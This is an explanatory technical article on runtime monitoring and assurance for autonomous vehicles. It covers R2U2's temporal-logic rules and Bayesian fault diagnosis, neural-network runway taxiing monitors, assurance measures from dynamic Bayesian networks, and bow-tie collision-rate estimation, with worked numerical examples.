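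The arrow means "if … then", so the formula's requirement applies only at moments when there is a command. R2U2 first has to turn the altimeter's readings into a yes-or-no signal. It smooths them, calculates their rate of change and compares the rate with a threshold, such as 5 feet per second.

Suppose the command arrives at second 0 and R2U2 checks once a second. The table shows the verdict on that command over time in two invented flights.

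| Second | Flight A: rising? | Verdict | Flight B: rising? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | not yet known | no | not yet known |
| 3 | no | not yet known | no | not yet known |
| 4 | yes | true | no | not yet known |
| 9 | yes | true | no | not yet known |
| 10 | yes | true | no | false |

In flight A, nothing after second 4 can change the verdict. In flight B, the aircraft could still start to climb until second 10, so the verdict isn't final until then.

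R2U2 builds two observers for each such rule. One gives the final verdict as soon as the data determine it. The other outputs a result at every clock tick, which is "maybe" while the verdict is undetermined. Schumann and colleagues point out that most earlier monitors reported only violations. Those monitors would have reported nothing throughout flight A and for the first ten seconds of flight B.

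Under the example rules for the Swift, the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of the take-off command and must not draw more than 50 amperes from the battery for over 30 seconds. Another rule compares two instruments. If the vertical speed has been positive for five seconds, the barometric altimeter must show a climb within the next two seconds.

Even a simple rule can contain a hidden assumption. One rule requires the aircraft to fly faster than its stall speed whenever it is higher than the runway. If the airfield is on a hill, an aircraft flying over a nearby valley may be lower than the runway. The rule then holds at any speed, so the monitor would not report a stall.

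### From a broken rule to a cause

If the altitude does not rise after a climb command, the engine may have failed, the altimeter may be stuck or the command may never have reached the control surfaces. The right response depends on the cause, since an aircraft with a stuck altimeter can rely on another sensor, but one with a failed engine may need to land. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in NASA's experimental mapping rovers, which also run R2U2. A rover that receives an order to move but registers no speed may have a faulty motor or may be spinning its wheels in dust, and the motor current helps to distinguish the two.

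R2U2 passes the verdicts on its rules to a Bayesian network, together with filtered sensor signals. Some nodes in the network are observed, such as commands and instrument readings. The hidden nodes include status nodes, which represent what the aircraft is really doing, and health nodes, which represent whether each sensor or piece of software works. A reading depends on both status and health, because a working sensor tracks the true status while a broken one tracks it poorly or not at all.

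### Two altimeters that disagree

Schumann and colleagues publish the full probability tables for a network that diagnoses the Swift's altimeters. In the network, the aircraft is equally likely to be climbing or descending. The barometric altimeter is healthy with probability 0.9 and the more error-prone laser altimeter with probability 0.7. A healthy altimeter always shows the right direction, while a broken one is equally likely to show either. The vertical speed from the inertial unit has the right direction with probability 0.7 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, and is otherwise too small to indicate either.

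Suppose the barometric altimeter shows a climb and the laser altimeter shows a descent. At least one is broken. If only the laser altimeter is broken, the aircraft must be climbing, and the joint probability of this case and the two readings is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0675. The same calculation gives 0.0175 for a fault in the barometric altimeter alone and 0.0075 for faults in both. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum gives the first column of percentages below. The percentages in the other two columns are also based on the inertial unit's reading.

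| Explanation | Altimeters only | Inertial unit shows climb | Inertial unit shows descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laser altimeter is faulty | 73% | 91% | 31% |
| Only the barometric altimeter is faulty | 19% | 3% | 56% |
| Both are faulty | 8% | 6% | 14% |

If the third signal shows a climb, it confirms the diagnosis. A descent reverses the diagnosis but leaves considerable doubt, because the network's prior reliability for the barometric altimeter was higher.

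The network does not account for changes in terrain. A laser altimeter measures height above the ground, while a barometric altimeter measures height above sea level. If an aircraft climbs over a hillside that rises more steeply than the aircraft does, the altimeters will give these same conflicting readings even though both are working correctly, and the network will put the probability of a laser fault at about 97%. Engineers could fix this by adding a terrain map and another node, but data collected only over flat country would never show that the node was needed.

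The rules can also use the diagnosis. One example rule requires the probability that the laser altimeter is healthy to be above 80% whenever the aircraft is below 1,000 feet. When all three signals show a climb, the network calculates a probability of only 82%, because a broken altimeter is still right half the time by chance. A single contrary reading from the inertial unit lowers it to 77%, which breaks the rule even though the two altimeters agree. The network has no memory from one tick to the next, so engineers need a temporal formula that ignores such dips unless they last.

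### Inference in a fixed time

Flight hardware has to finish each calculation before the next data arrive. R2U2 therefore does most of the work before take-off, by compiling the network into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. The starting point is the sum

$$f = \sum_{\text{all combinations}} \ \prod \lambda_x \prod \theta_{x \mid u},$$

where θ is the table entry for a node's state x given its parents' states u. Each λ is a switch, set to 1 if a state is consistent with the observations and to 0 if not. Written out in full, the sum for the altimeter network has 96 terms, and for a large network it would be hopelessly long. The compiler shortens it by taking out common factors, as when ab + ac becomes a(b + c).

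In flight, R2U2 sets the switches and makes two passes through the circuit. The upward pass computes f, the probability of the observations. In the example with the inertial unit showing a climb, f is 0.052. The downward pass computes the derivative of f with respect to each switch. For the switch "laser altimeter healthy", the derivative is 0.00175, the sum of the terms in which that altimeter is healthy. Dividing this by 0.052 gives the 3% in the table. The same two passes also give the probabilities for every other health node.

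The number of operations does not depend on the observations, so engineers know the running time in advance. The chip evaluated the altimeter network 660 times a second, while aircraft control loops typically run 50 to 200 times a second. To save space, the hardware stores probabilities in 18 bits, in steps of about four in a million. This is precise enough for an unreliable altimeter but far too coarse for the one-in-a-billion failure rates of commercial aviation. Some networks remain intractable even after compilation, but engineers will discover before flight that the circuit is too large.

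### Tests with data from the Swift

Schumann and colleagues played recorded flight data through R2U2 as if it were arriving live. In one flight, the laser altimeter had failed for a time. The estimated probability that it was healthy fell during the outage, while the barometric altimeter's stayed high.

A second real fault had grounded the Swift for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, describe how a mismatched setting made buffers overflow, so that more and more data packets from the magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field, arrived corrupted. R2U2 found the problem in the recorded data with rules such as these:

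- the magnetometer sends 63 to 66 packets a second;
- no more than one packet in 30 seconds is bad;
- when the aircraft turns, the magnetometer registers the movement, with at most a few exceptions close together.

The Bayesian network took the results of six rules as input and had five health nodes, one for each possible fault. It separated most of the faults, but one pattern of broken rules fitted a defective sensor and a receiver error in the flight computer equally well. Rozier and Schumann would use prior probabilities to choose between the two, since sensor defects are more common. This is reasonable, but the network will then misdiagnose the receiver error as a sensor defect every time it occurs.

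The third fault, which was simulated, comes from a deliberately flawed software design in which the flight computer logs every message to its file system before passing it on. As the file system fills up, writing takes longer, steering messages arrive late and the aircraft begins to oscillate up and down. No component reports an error. R2U2 detected the oscillation from the frequencies in the altitude signal, and the Bayesian network lowered its health estimate for the software but not for the sensors. It could not narrow down the cause much further, because the separate health estimates for the file system and the message queue hardly changed.

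These three episodes are too few to estimate how often R2U2 would miss a fault or raise a false alarm. The magnetometer rules were also a response to a known incident. R2U2 could have prevented the Swift's two days on the ground only if somebody had written those rules beforehand.

### Following a runway centreline by camera

Rules are harder to write for a neural network that interprets camera images than for an altimeter, which fails in a few well-known ways. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) addresses this problem for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. All the tests ran in the X-Plane flight simulator.

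They used SYSAI, a statistical framework that explores a system before deployment, to find suitable limits for the rules. One simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes, so trying every combination of conditions would take too long. Instead, SYSAI fits a model to the runs so far and picks conditions for the next run near the suspected boundary between success and failure, where a result is most informative.

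The first boundary was the greatest distance the aircraft may stray from the centreline. Across runs with varied starting positions and headings, almost none stayed within 30 feet, about half within 40 feet, and all within 50 feet. Runs that started to the left of the line went much better than those that started to the right. For the 40-foot limit, SYSAI mapped the starting positions and headings from which a run succeeds. R2U2 can then check whether the aircraft starts inside an ellipse that approximates this region.

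The time of day mattered even more. The network had been trained on images taken at 9 a.m. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the network performed worse because the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. He and colleagues call the success rate satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), a later and fuller account, reports the drop in performance after 2 p.m. but includes a rule that allows operation until 2:30. Clock time is only a rough guide to the sun's position, which changes with the season. Separate rules on image brightness and blur should transfer better to other days and runways.

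Other rules concern the network's output. The estimates must not freeze, jump about or oscillate, and the aircraft must not spend more than 10 seconds near the right edge while pointing further right. These rules are weak because they rely on position estimates from the neural network under test. If the network is consistently 20 feet out, its estimates may look smooth and plausible and break no rule. He and Schumann add satellite navigation as a cross-check but do not treat it as verified. NASA researchers have also built a dynamic Bayesian network to estimate the distance from the centreline.

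### Dirt on the lens

He and his colleagues represented dirt or an insect on the lens as a black square in the image. The square did little harm over most of the picture, but it was dangerous near the horizon and especially close to the front wheel, where the neural network probably detects the painted line. R2U2 therefore compares the spot's position with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas and reacts only if the obstruction lasts. A monitor that shut the system down for any spot of a certain size would raise many false alarms.

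He and Schumann also had a second neural network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. When a spot appears in one of the first network's critical areas, the monitor switches to the second. If neither is good enough, control passes to a conventional fallback, which could be as simple as stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator. The usual runtime-assurance architecture has no second network, only the trusted fallback.

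Switching too readily can also be dangerous. A shorter 2023 version of the work by He and Schumann gives a switching rule for blurred images. The blur must last 10 seconds, and the second network must have been inactive for the previous 20. These conditions prevent rapid switching back and forth, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second, the limit in one of the example rules, can travel 50 metres before the monitor responds.

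The results show where each network fails and how the monitor would choose between them, but not how many runway departures the monitor prevented or how many false alarms it raised. They also provide little evidence about R2U2's probabilistic half, since He and colleagues combined the checks with yes-or-no conditions and left the Bayesian network for future work.

### What the logic guarantees

R2U2's developers have proved that, given correct yes-or-no inputs, their temporal algorithms return the right verdict within a known time. This proof does not automatically extend to the software that runs the algorithms. In 2017 Rozier and Schumann described the existing versions as research prototypes that they had not checked in every configuration. The tool has since changed considerably, and its *Overview* now lists versions written in C and Rust.

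The proof does not cover whether a formula expresses what the engineers meant. Sljivo and colleagues write their rovers' rules in a restricted form of English, which software translates into temporal logic and illustrates with sample timelines. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, 2025) presents a visual tool that lets users watch R2U2 evaluate a formula and check that it behaves as intended. These tools help with badly written rules but do not reveal whether a rule is missing.

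The rover project also connects the monitors to a safety case. Its engineers initially assumed that two safeguards would each catch 99% of the large position errors they were meant to stop. The ground station now counts the errors detected. As with missed pedestrians, undetected errors don't appear in the count, so checking the 99% figure requires an independent measurement of position.

### Where the probabilities come from

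The altimeter network's priors of 0.9 and 0.7 are round numbers that reflect the engineers' opinion of the two instruments, but the diagnosis does not depend heavily on them. If both priors were 0.9, and the altimeters disagreed while the inertial unit showed a climb, the most probable cause would still be a fault in the laser altimeter alone, at 83% instead of 91%. However, a rule with a threshold between those two figures would give a different verdict depending on the priors, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

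Kulkarni and Schumann (2025), in *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, derive the network from a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering record of how each part can fail and what follows. The probabilities come from failure-time data, past faults and expert judgement, and should account for the sensors' false alarms and missed detections. A mean time between failures needs careful conversion because it measures how often faults begin. The network needs the probability that a fault is present now, which also depends on how long faults last.

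They also pass "maybe" verdicts to the network as a third possible observation. The network then has information before a deadline expires, but its tables are harder to fill in because the probability of "maybe" depends on how recently a command arrived as well as on whether anything is broken.

The main example is a simulated electric drive for an unmanned aircraft. When a motor bearing begins to fail, the current rises first and the temperature later. By the time the motor is hot, the Bayesian network assigns high probabilities to both a bad bearing and a bad winding, so these probabilities alone don't show which is at fault. A temporal formula applied to the network's output checks which fault became probable first, and this correctly identified the bearing after a short delay.

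Kulkarni and Schumann argue that a dynamic Bayesian network would be much larger. R2U2 stores 90 numbers to ignore voltage dips over 90 measurements, while they say a dynamic network would need 90 copies of itself. They overstate the difference, because a dynamic network that tracks only the present state can work with two adjacent steps at a time. But it would need an extra node to count how long a dip has lasted, and another for each further rule about duration.

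## A taxiing aircraft: estimating how far it is from the centreline

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) treats the aircraft's true position as unknown, whereas several of He and Schumann's rules rely on the neural network's position estimates. Its dynamic Bayesian network estimates the probability of each position and uses these to calculate the probability that the aircraft is less than 2 m from the centreline.

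The aircraft is unmanned and has a camera on one wing, pointing towards the nose. As in He and Schumann's tests, a conventional controller steers using a neural network's estimates of distance from the centreline and heading error, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. This network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and it estimates the distance from the nose wheel to the centreline. If it estimates that the nose wheel is on the centreline when the wheel is 3 m to the left, the controller will not correct the offset.

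### Confidence in a property

An assurance property is a statement that should be true of the system, such as "the aircraft is less than 2 m from the centreline". An assurance measure is the probability that the property holds, given the evidence so far. Here it is

$$\Pr(|d_t| < 2\ \text{m} \mid \text{evidence up to time } t),$$

where d is the true distance, negative to the left of the line and positive to the right.

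A property check would pass an estimate of 1.2 m whether the image is sharp or half in shadow. The assurance measure might be 97% for the sharp image and 60% for the shadowed one (both figures are invented), because it expresses confidence in the system's estimate of its position. Asaadi and colleagues add that an assurance measure can combine several sources, including ordinary monitors, and can cover future states, while most monitors describe only the current state.

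The 2 m limit concerns reliability. An aircraft 2.5 m from the centreline has failed to taxi as intended but is still on the pavement. The corresponding safety property is that the aircraft stays on the runway, and its limit would be half the runway's width. Exceeding the 2 m limit is a hazard, while leaving the runway is a mishap, so this assurance measure does not give the probability of a mishap.

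### Five quantities and the arrows between them

The Bayesian network has five nodes at each time step. Only the true distance is hidden.

| Quantity | Possible values |
|---|---|
| True distance | Nine bands, with boundaries at 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 m on each side of the line |
| Neural network's distance estimate | Six bands, with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 m on each side |
| Neural network's heading estimate | Three bands: more than 3° to the left, within 3°, more than 3° to the right |
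| Camera image | Brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Out-of-distribution flag | Yes or no |

The true distance from the centreline is divided into nine bands. Seven of them, each about 0.57 m wide, cover the 2 m on either side of the centreline, and the outer two run from there to the edges of the runway. Coarse bands lose detail, but they keep the calculation small enough to run on board.

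All the arrows lead to the current true distance, and three of them start at the previous time step. The previous true distance matters because an aircraft cannot jump sideways, and the two previous estimates matter because the controller used them to steer. The network can therefore represent the effect of a wrong estimate. For example, if an aircraft is on the centreline but is estimated to be 2 m to the right of it, the aircraft will probably be left of the line a moment later.

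The other two arrows start at the current image and the current flag. An image is usually good evidence of the aircraft's position, but it is not treated as reliable once the flag marks it as unlike the training data. The arrow from image to position runs against cause and effect, since the aircraft's position determines what the camera records. An arrow in the causal direction would need a model of how probable each image is at each position, which is hard to build when each image consists of 216,000 numbers. With the arrow reversed, a classifier can supply the probability of each position directly.

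### Fitting the probabilities

The arrows from the previous step require a table with 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 combinations of parent states and nine probabilities for each. Engineers could calculate these probabilities from a full physical model of the aircraft, but Asaadi and colleagues considered such a model unlikely to be available for systems with learned components. They instead fitted the table to simulated taxi runs in which the true distance was known, using a multinomial distribution, which extends the coin toss to more than two outcomes, and a uniform prior. In the simplest version, fitting means counting. If one combination occurs 200 times in the data and the aircraft stays in the same band at the next step in 150 of them, the probability of staying is 0.75.

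Images needed another method. The first attempt by Asaadi, Denney and Pai, from a 2019 conference, dealt only with the neural network. Its online edition, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), used a Gaussian process to predict the network's error on each image from its known errors on similar images. Suppose there is a single reference image, the error on it was e, and its similarity to the new image is k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted error is then ke, and the variance of the prediction is s²(1 − k²), where s² is the variance before any data. The prediction has no uncertainty if the images are identical, and is no better than having no data if they are unrelated.

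In the same conditions as the reference images, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so the predictions were slightly overconfident. The uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and in evening light, so a rise might help detect unfamiliar images. It also rose for about the first 350 images of a run in familiar conditions, and Asaadi and colleagues suspect that they had not sampled those conditions enough. A rise can therefore indicate a gap in the monitor's own data as well as an unfamiliar image. The work also showed that the neural network was vulnerable to outlying images, which is why the later Bayesian network has an out-of-distribution flag.

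A Gaussian process takes a lot of computation for data as large as images, so the Bayesian network uses 280 decision trees instead. A decision tree sorts an image by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some value, until it reaches a group of similar training images. Each group had at least 10 images. If a group has 10 images and seven of them come from the band between 0.28 and 0.85 m to the right, the tree gives that band a probability of 0.7. One tree's probabilities are crude, but a combination of many trees, each grown from a different random sample, is usually more accurate.

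A decision tree assigns every image to some group, even if the image has little in common with the others in that group. A picture of the runway taken through a smeared lens still gets definite-looking probabilities. The decision trees therefore depend on the out-of-distribution flag as much as the original neural network would.

### Looking two seconds ahead

The Bayesian network also forecasts the aircraft's position over the next two seconds, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. It starts from the current probabilities and applies the transition table at each step, using the last known estimates throughout because it has no new images to use. Asaadi and colleagues chose two seconds because the aircraft would take about that long to run off the side of the runway after passing the 2 m limit, given the runway's size and the highest permitted taxiing speed.

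A small example with invented numbers shows why the forecast becomes less certain with each step. Suppose an aircraft is pointing slightly away from the line. In each step it moves one band outwards with probability 0.15, moves one band inwards with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays in the same band. To keep the sums simple, we assume that an aircraft that passes 2 m stays beyond it. The table gives the probability of being 2 m or more from the line for two starting positions.

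| Seconds ahead | Starting 0.85 to 1.43 m from the line | Starting 1.43 to 2 m from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.33 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.66 | 2% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 37% |
| 1.32 | 10% | 45% |
| 1.65 | 15% | 51% |
| 1.98 | 20% | 57% |

Each step adds possible movements, and no new observation rules any of them out. The probability that the first aircraft is in its original band falls from 100% to 36% over the two seconds. Both aircraft pass a property check at the start, but the forecast gives the second aircraft a better than one-in-three chance of being over the limit within one second.

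In the real model, the starting position is uncertain too. In one simulated run, the probability that the aircraft was within 2 m at the current moment was about 95%, and the most probable band was the one the aircraft was actually in. When the next image arrives, the computer updates the probabilities and makes a new forecast.

### From a probability to a command

The claim that the aircraft is taxiing correctly fails when the probability of being 2 m or more from the line reaches 0.3:

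$$\Pr(|d_t| \geq 2\ \text{m}) \geq 0.3.$$

Asaadi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 with their industrial partners, using conservative assumptions about how the aircraft moves. A lower threshold would cause more unnecessary stops, and a higher one would leave less time to keep the aircraft from running off the side. The choice rests on engineering judgement, but it implies a ratio between two losses. Let S be the loss from an unnecessary stop and V the loss from an ignored violation. If the probability of a violation is p, stopping is worthwhile when pV is greater than (1 − p)S, so a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to V being about 2.3 times S. That ratio would be far too low if "violation" meant leaving the runway, but it is easier to defend for a 2 m limit with pavement to spare.

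The software turned the assurance measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop, using the threshold and a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the side in its current state. The model is important because the same 35% chance of being 2 m off the centreline is more serious on a narrow runway at speed than on a wide one at walking pace. Asaadi and colleagues left a more principled way to choose the response, based on decision theory, to future work.

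The threshold fits awkwardly with how the network handles observations that differ from the data used to build its tables. In those cases, the network falls back on a uniform distribution over the nine bands, which Asaadi and colleagues count as an advantage because it reflects the lack of knowledge. But seven of the nine bands are within 2 m, so the probability of a violation is 2/9, or 22%. The claim would still hold, and the aircraft would continue unless the overrun model intervened. If the probability were instead spread evenly over the width of a 45 m runway, the figure would be 91%. Engineers could avoid the problem by making the out-of-distribution flag a separate reason to slow down.

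### Results in simulated taxi runs

Asaadi and colleagues built the Bayesian network from about 37,000 flight simulator images and tested it in combinations of weather and time of day that they had left out of that data. They applied a threshold to its assurance measure and compared the results with those of the original system, which only checked whether the neural network's uncertain distance estimate was below 2 m.

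Sensitivity is the share of moments a model classifies correctly when the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, and specificity is the same share when the aircraft is 2 m or more away. Low sensitivity causes needless stops, while low specificity is dangerous because the aircraft carries on when it is off course. The first three rows of results are for a neural network trained on afternoon images in clear and overcast weather, and the last two are for one trained only in clear weather.

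| Test conditions | Original system: sensitivity | Original system: specificity | Bayesian network: sensitivity | Bayesian network: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The most striking result came from the overcast test at 12:15. Of every 100 moments when the aircraft was at least 2 m off the centreline, the original system detected about one and the Bayesian network 99. The original system's perfect sensitivity means little here, because a system that always output "within 2 m" would get the same score. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the neural network's estimates were biased in these conditions. Unlike the Bayesian network, a standard Kalman filter, a common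 method for tracking position from noisy readings, assumes that errors average out to zero, so a constant bias would cause it to fail too.

At a sensitivity of 0.8, the monitor also classified one in five on-course moments as violations. If the aircraft were off course 5% of the time, only about a fifth of the alarms would be correct. An aircraft that stopped at every alarm would hardly move, so a practical version would have to wait until the alarm had persisted for several steps, which would use up some of the two seconds of warning.

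The Bayesian network did less well in the clear test at 11:45. Its specificity of 0.8 means that it missed one violation in five, even though the test fell within what Asaadi and colleagues call "clear morning", one of the training conditions. The original system's specificity was far worse, at 0.2.

Asaadi and colleagues did not test versions of the Bayesian network with each part removed, so the results do not show whether the improvement came from the memory of earlier positions, the decision trees or the flag. They also used the training conditions of both neural networks to build the Bayesian network, so it may have drawn on overcast afternoons that were missing from the second neural network's training. In that case, a neural network with more varied training might have achieved part of the improvement by itself.

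The perfect scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how many off-course moments the tests included. If there were 300 independent ones and the network caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Consecutive images from one taxi run are far from independent, so the effective number of independent moments is smaller than the number of images. All the tests took place in a simulator, and the unseen conditions were similar to those used to build the model. The time of day and cloud cover differed, but there was no fog, rain or snow. Asaadi and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic" and say that the validation is not exhaustive.

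Good scores at one threshold also do not show that a model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model that gave a probability of 0.31 for every real violation and 0.29 for everything else would score 1 on both measures at a threshold of 0.3. Its probabilities would be badly wrong, and raising the threshold to 0.35 would make it miss every violation. The slowing and stopping rules depend on the size of the probability as well as which side of the threshold it falls on, so they need good calibration, which the table does not demonstrate.

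### Dynamic assurance cases

The assurance measure is part of a larger plan that Denney and Pai began with Habli in 2015, when they proposed a "dynamic safety case". This connects monitoring to changes in the safety argument, so that the argument and the system develop together. The later term "dynamic assurance case" covers reliability and other properties besides safety. In December 2020, the magazine article *Dynamic Assurance Cases* presented the concept as a general framework, with an architecture for systems that have learned components.

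Under the plan, the computer recalculates the assurance measure while the aircraft taxis, and the aircraft responds to the result. The written argument changes only between missions, at set points, because it is meant to convince people such as regulators, who could not use an argument that changed three times a second.

The conference slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) show one way to link the two. An engineer attaches a condition to a piece of evidence, for example that a signal arrived in each of the last three time steps. Software then colours the evidence green, orange or red, and the colours spread upwards through the argument. A claim is green only if every claim beneath it is green. Under a strict rule, one red claim turns the claim above it red, while under a permissive rule this happens only if none of the others is green. The strict rule suits claims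 that must all be true, but it would raise needless alarms where two sensors back each other up and one fails.

In the more recent *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use the same taxiing example to derive indicators of safety over many missions.

### From the simulator to an aircraft

Some of this work was tested on a real aircraft. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded it under the Assured Autonomy programme, and Boeing supplied the test platforms. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT (where Asaadi and colleagues worked) tried their tools on a simulation rig and a small test aircraft. When an obstacle appeared during taxiing, the aircraft went around it. When the camera feed became noisy or obscured, the aircraft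 stopped until it could continue safely.

DARPA credits these responses to the teams' assurance methods in general, which does not show that the Bayesian network triggered them. Asaadi and colleagues report that they deployed a display of the assurance measure in the system for the crew who observed safety during tests. They used feedback from their industrial partners to develop the display, and also calculated the measure for a second limit of 1.43 m to meet the partners' needs. Slides by Denney and colleagues show a version with the forecast, the probability of a violation, a warning about unusual images and the chosen response. The examples include shadows, an obscured centreline and a runway intersection where the line is missing. None of these accounts gives the accuracy of the network's probabilities on a real runway.

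Other researchers studied the same taxiing system, which Boeing calls TaxiNet, with different methods. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the Berkeley team simulated 30-second runs from many starting conditions to find failures before deployment. Boeing's main requirement for that work was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, so an aircraft 1.8 m away would violate it but still satisfy the 2 m property. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the aircraft's position and heading into a few states and calculates the probability that it eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far. This is closer to the probability of a mishap, but it is calculated in advance for the system as a whole, not for the trip in progress.

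For the same DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace designed a runtime assurance architecture with several different monitors built from conventional algorithms. Its *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the awkward question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. The Bayesian network partly meets this requirement. An engineer can read its arrows and inspect its transition table, and Asaadi and colleagues argue that its simplicity makes formal verification feasible. But the 280 decision trees are also learned, and they have no more of a specification than the neural network does. Asaadi and colleagues had not yet verified the software that runs the model.

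Boeing has since continued this work with larger aircraft. In early 2025, a single-engine Cessna Caravan steered itself along a runway at NASA's Ames Research Center while the crew confirmed each instruction and monitored the aircraft throughout (Boeing, 2025). In further tests with Boeing, which NASA reported in 2026, aircraft followed digital taxi routes autonomously while researchers monitored sensors designed to detect vehicles in the way. Neither account mentions a Bayesian network, and Boeing has not said whether the current system estimates its chance of straying from the centreline.

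## A simulated car and underwater vehicle: estimating collision rates from hazard diagrams

The Bayesian network for the taxiing aircraft estimates the probability of a hazard, that the aircraft is too far from the centreline. To estimate the probability of a mishap, a monitor also needs a model of what happens after the hazard, including how often a second safeguard fails. ReSonAte (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems), which Hartsell and colleagues developed at Vanderbilt University, takes this model from a bow-tie diagram, which many safety engineers already draw before deployment. It calculates an expected number of collisions per minute and updates it as the weather, the faults and the outputs of other monitors change.

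### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows how an accident could develop, from left to right. The top event, in the middle, is the moment when control is lost. Lines connect it to the threats on the left that can cause it and the consequences on the right that can follow, which gives the diagram its bow-tie shape. Barriers are drawn on these lines. A prevention barrier stops a threat from causing the top event, and a recovery barrier stops the top event from ending in harm.

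The top event comes before any accident and may not lead to one. DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation regulator, gives the example of an engine failure, after which a crew may still land safely. It counts a system as a barrier only if the system does the whole job. A system that detects and puts out fires qualifies, but a fire detector alone does not, because it only reports the fire. Engineers can also add to the diagram factors that weaken a barrier, which CAA's *Creating BowTies* (2020), a short guide from the British civil aviation regulator, calls escalation factors. According to the guide, sticky notes on a wall are enough to build a diagram. An ordinary bow-tie is a tool for discussion and needs no probabilities.

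Hartsell and colleagues drew this one for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator:

| Part of the diagram | For the simulated car |
|---|---|
| Threats | A pedestrian crossing the road; another vehicle in the car's path |
| Prevention barriers | A neural network that steers and sets the speed, counted once for each threat |
| Top event | The car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed |
| Recovery barrier | Automatic emergency braking |
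| Consequence | A collision |

The neural network uses three forward-facing cameras. The emergency brake uses radar to measure the distance to the nearest object, and overrides the network when the car needs more than that distance to stop. In bow-tie guidance, "hazard" means the ordinary activity that could go wrong, which here is driving on a road with obstructions. The top event is closer to what the American military standard calls a hazard.

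### From threats to collisions

ReSonAte adds numbers to the diagram. Each threat has a rate, such as 1.5 vehicles in the car's path per minute, and each barrier has a probability of success. Both can depend on the current state s of the vehicle and its surroundings. The rate of the top event is

$$R(\text{top} \mid s) = \sum_i R(T_i \mid s) \prod_j \bigl(1 - P(b_{ij} \mid s)\bigr),$$

where T_i is a threat and b_ij are the barriers between it and the top event. In words, ReSonAte multiplies the rate of each threat by the probability that every barrier in its way fails, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by the probability that the recovery barriers fail as well, which gives the collision rate λ.

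In an example with invented numbers, the car meets 0.5 crossing pedestrians and 1.5 vehicles in its path per minute. In clear weather the neural network deals safely with 90% of the pedestrians and 80% of the vehicles, so the top event occurs 0.5 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 times a minute. If emergency braking works 90% of the time, the collision rate is 0.035 per minute. In rain these three success rates fall to 80%, 70% and 60%, and if the radar breaks down, emergency braking never works.

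The probability of at least one collision within time t is 1 − exp(−λt) if the collision rate λ stays constant and one collision does not make another more likely.

| Conditions | Collisions per minute | Probability within 1 minute | Probability within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.035 | 3.4% | 30% |
| Rain | 0.22 | 20% | 89% |
| Clear, radar failed | 0.35 | 30% | 97% |

In rain, multiplying the rate by ten minutes gives 2.2 expected collisions, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. Converting the expected number to a probability makes less difference when the rate is small. Over one minute in clear weather, 0.035 expected collisions correspond to a 3.4% probability of at least one.

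To decide whether an estimated rate is acceptable, engineers assign each event a severity class and set a maximum rate for each class. Collisions are classed as "catastrophic". If the estimated rate exceeds the limit, the software can mark the corresponding claim in the safety case as no longer valid and trigger a fallback action such as stopping the car. The experiments tested only the estimated likelihood of a collision, not its severity.

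### A more restricted graph than a Bayesian network

Bow-ties and Bayesian networks are both directed graphs without cycles, and ReSonAte attaches conditional probabilities to its graph much as a Bayesian network does. But a bow-tie allows only simple chains, in which each threat leads through its barriers to the top event and lines may join or split only at that event. Rain and camera faults are inputs to the function for each barrier rather than nodes in the graph. Hartsell and colleagues consider such chains sufficient for many common hazards, and the resulting sum is short enough to check by hand.

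One drawback is that ReSonAte cannot reason backwards from an event to its likely cause. If the car needs emergency braking to avoid a collision on a clear day, a Bayesian network could raise its estimate of the probability of a camera fault, as in the example of the missed obstacle in fog. ReSonAte would keep the same estimate unless a fault detector raised an alarm.

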